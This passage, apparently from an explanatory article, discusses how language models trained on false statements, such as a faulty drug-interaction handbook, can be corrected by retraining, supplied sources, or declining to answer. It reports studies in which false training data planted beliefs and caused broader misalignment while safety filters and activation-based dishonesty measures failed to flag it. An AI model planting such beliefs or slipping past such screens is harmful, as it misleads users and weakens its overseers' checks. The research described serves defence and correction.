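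Screening the training text wouldn't have helped. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of each false dataset. A method that measures traits such as dishonesty from a model's activations reacted to the falsehoods, but its measurements didn't predict which version would cause more misalignment.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think these results should worry developers who update facts, because a true correction contradicts a model's existing belief just as a falsehood does. But they trained models on true statements only for comparison, and didn't test a true correction of a false belief. A model may accept such a correction more easily because it fits better with the rest of what the model has learned. A belief based on a single line in a handbook may also be easier to change than one about Brexit. The researchers tested only one training method and two families of models, so the size of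 the risk for ordinary corrections is still unknown.

Training a model to repeat "these drugs are dangerous together" may teach it to make the statement without believing it. Documents that explain how one drug raises the level of the other, and what doctors do about it, give the model more reason to accept the correction. Slocum and colleagues used rich, varied documents of this kind to plant false beliefs, and the same technique might work at least as well for true ones. The developer should then check that the model gives the new answer across different wordings and tasks, and compare its general behaviour before and after the update.

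### Giving the model a trusted source

A pharmacist who can't retrain the model can include a reliable entry on the drug pair with her question. The entry is meant to keep the model from using its stored belief, which remains unchanged.

Small tests by Tian and Rizoiu suggest this can work even after training on false information. In one corrected model, supplying the true capital raised correct decisions from 43 of 55 to all 55, while an irrelevant fact raised them only to 44. They also gave the bushfire models an accurate description of the different kinds of police action. The false claim about arson arrests disappeared from all 12 answers, but three still gave a wrong number of people charged, a figure the description didn't include. The source should therefore contain the exact fact on which the decision depends.

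The simulated searches showed that a model may follow a supplied document just as readily when the document is wrong. The approach therefore depends on an accurate source that didn't copy the handbook. The pharmacist also has to supply a source every time, because the model will probably return to its earlier belief without one. She can spot many failures by comparing the answer with the entry she supplied. She could read the entry herself to answer a single yes/no question, so supplying it to the model is more useful when the answer is one part of a longer task, such as reviewing all of a patient's medicines.

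### Declining to answer

Sometimes nobody has a reliable answer, and the best choice is for the model to give none. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good that a right one does. Let b be the benefit of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one, and p the probability that the answer is right. If declining is worth nothing either way, answering is better only when

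p × b > (1 − p) × c.

If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, giving it makes sense as long as an error would be less than nine times as bad as a correct answer is good. At 70%, the limit is about 2.3 times. Missing a dangerous interaction could easily be five times as bad, in which case answering would make sense at the model's stated 90% but not at its measured 70%.

Declining on all 200 handbook pairs would prevent 60 errors and lose 140 right answers. If the pharmacist has only her rough list of 400 pairs, declining on the whole list would also lose about 180 right answers on pairs the handbook never covered. She can recover many of the lost answers by looking the pairs up, so declining works best as a signal to check elsewhere.

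The pharmacist can't rely on the model to decide when to decline a question, because the model is confident about the handbook entries. A separate program that compares each question with the list of affected pairs would be more reliable, as long as it recognises brand names and different wordings.

A developer can also train the model to decline to answer questions on the affected subject. *CURaTE* (2026), a study of unlearning, counts a response to a question about known false information as a success if it resembles "I don't know". Suppressing one wrong answer isn't enough, because the model may give another wrong answer. With a yes/no question, suppressing the wrong answer would leave the right one, but someone would first have to know which answer was wrong. Of these responses, the developer can justify teaching only "I don't know" for the 100 handbook pairs that nobody has checked.
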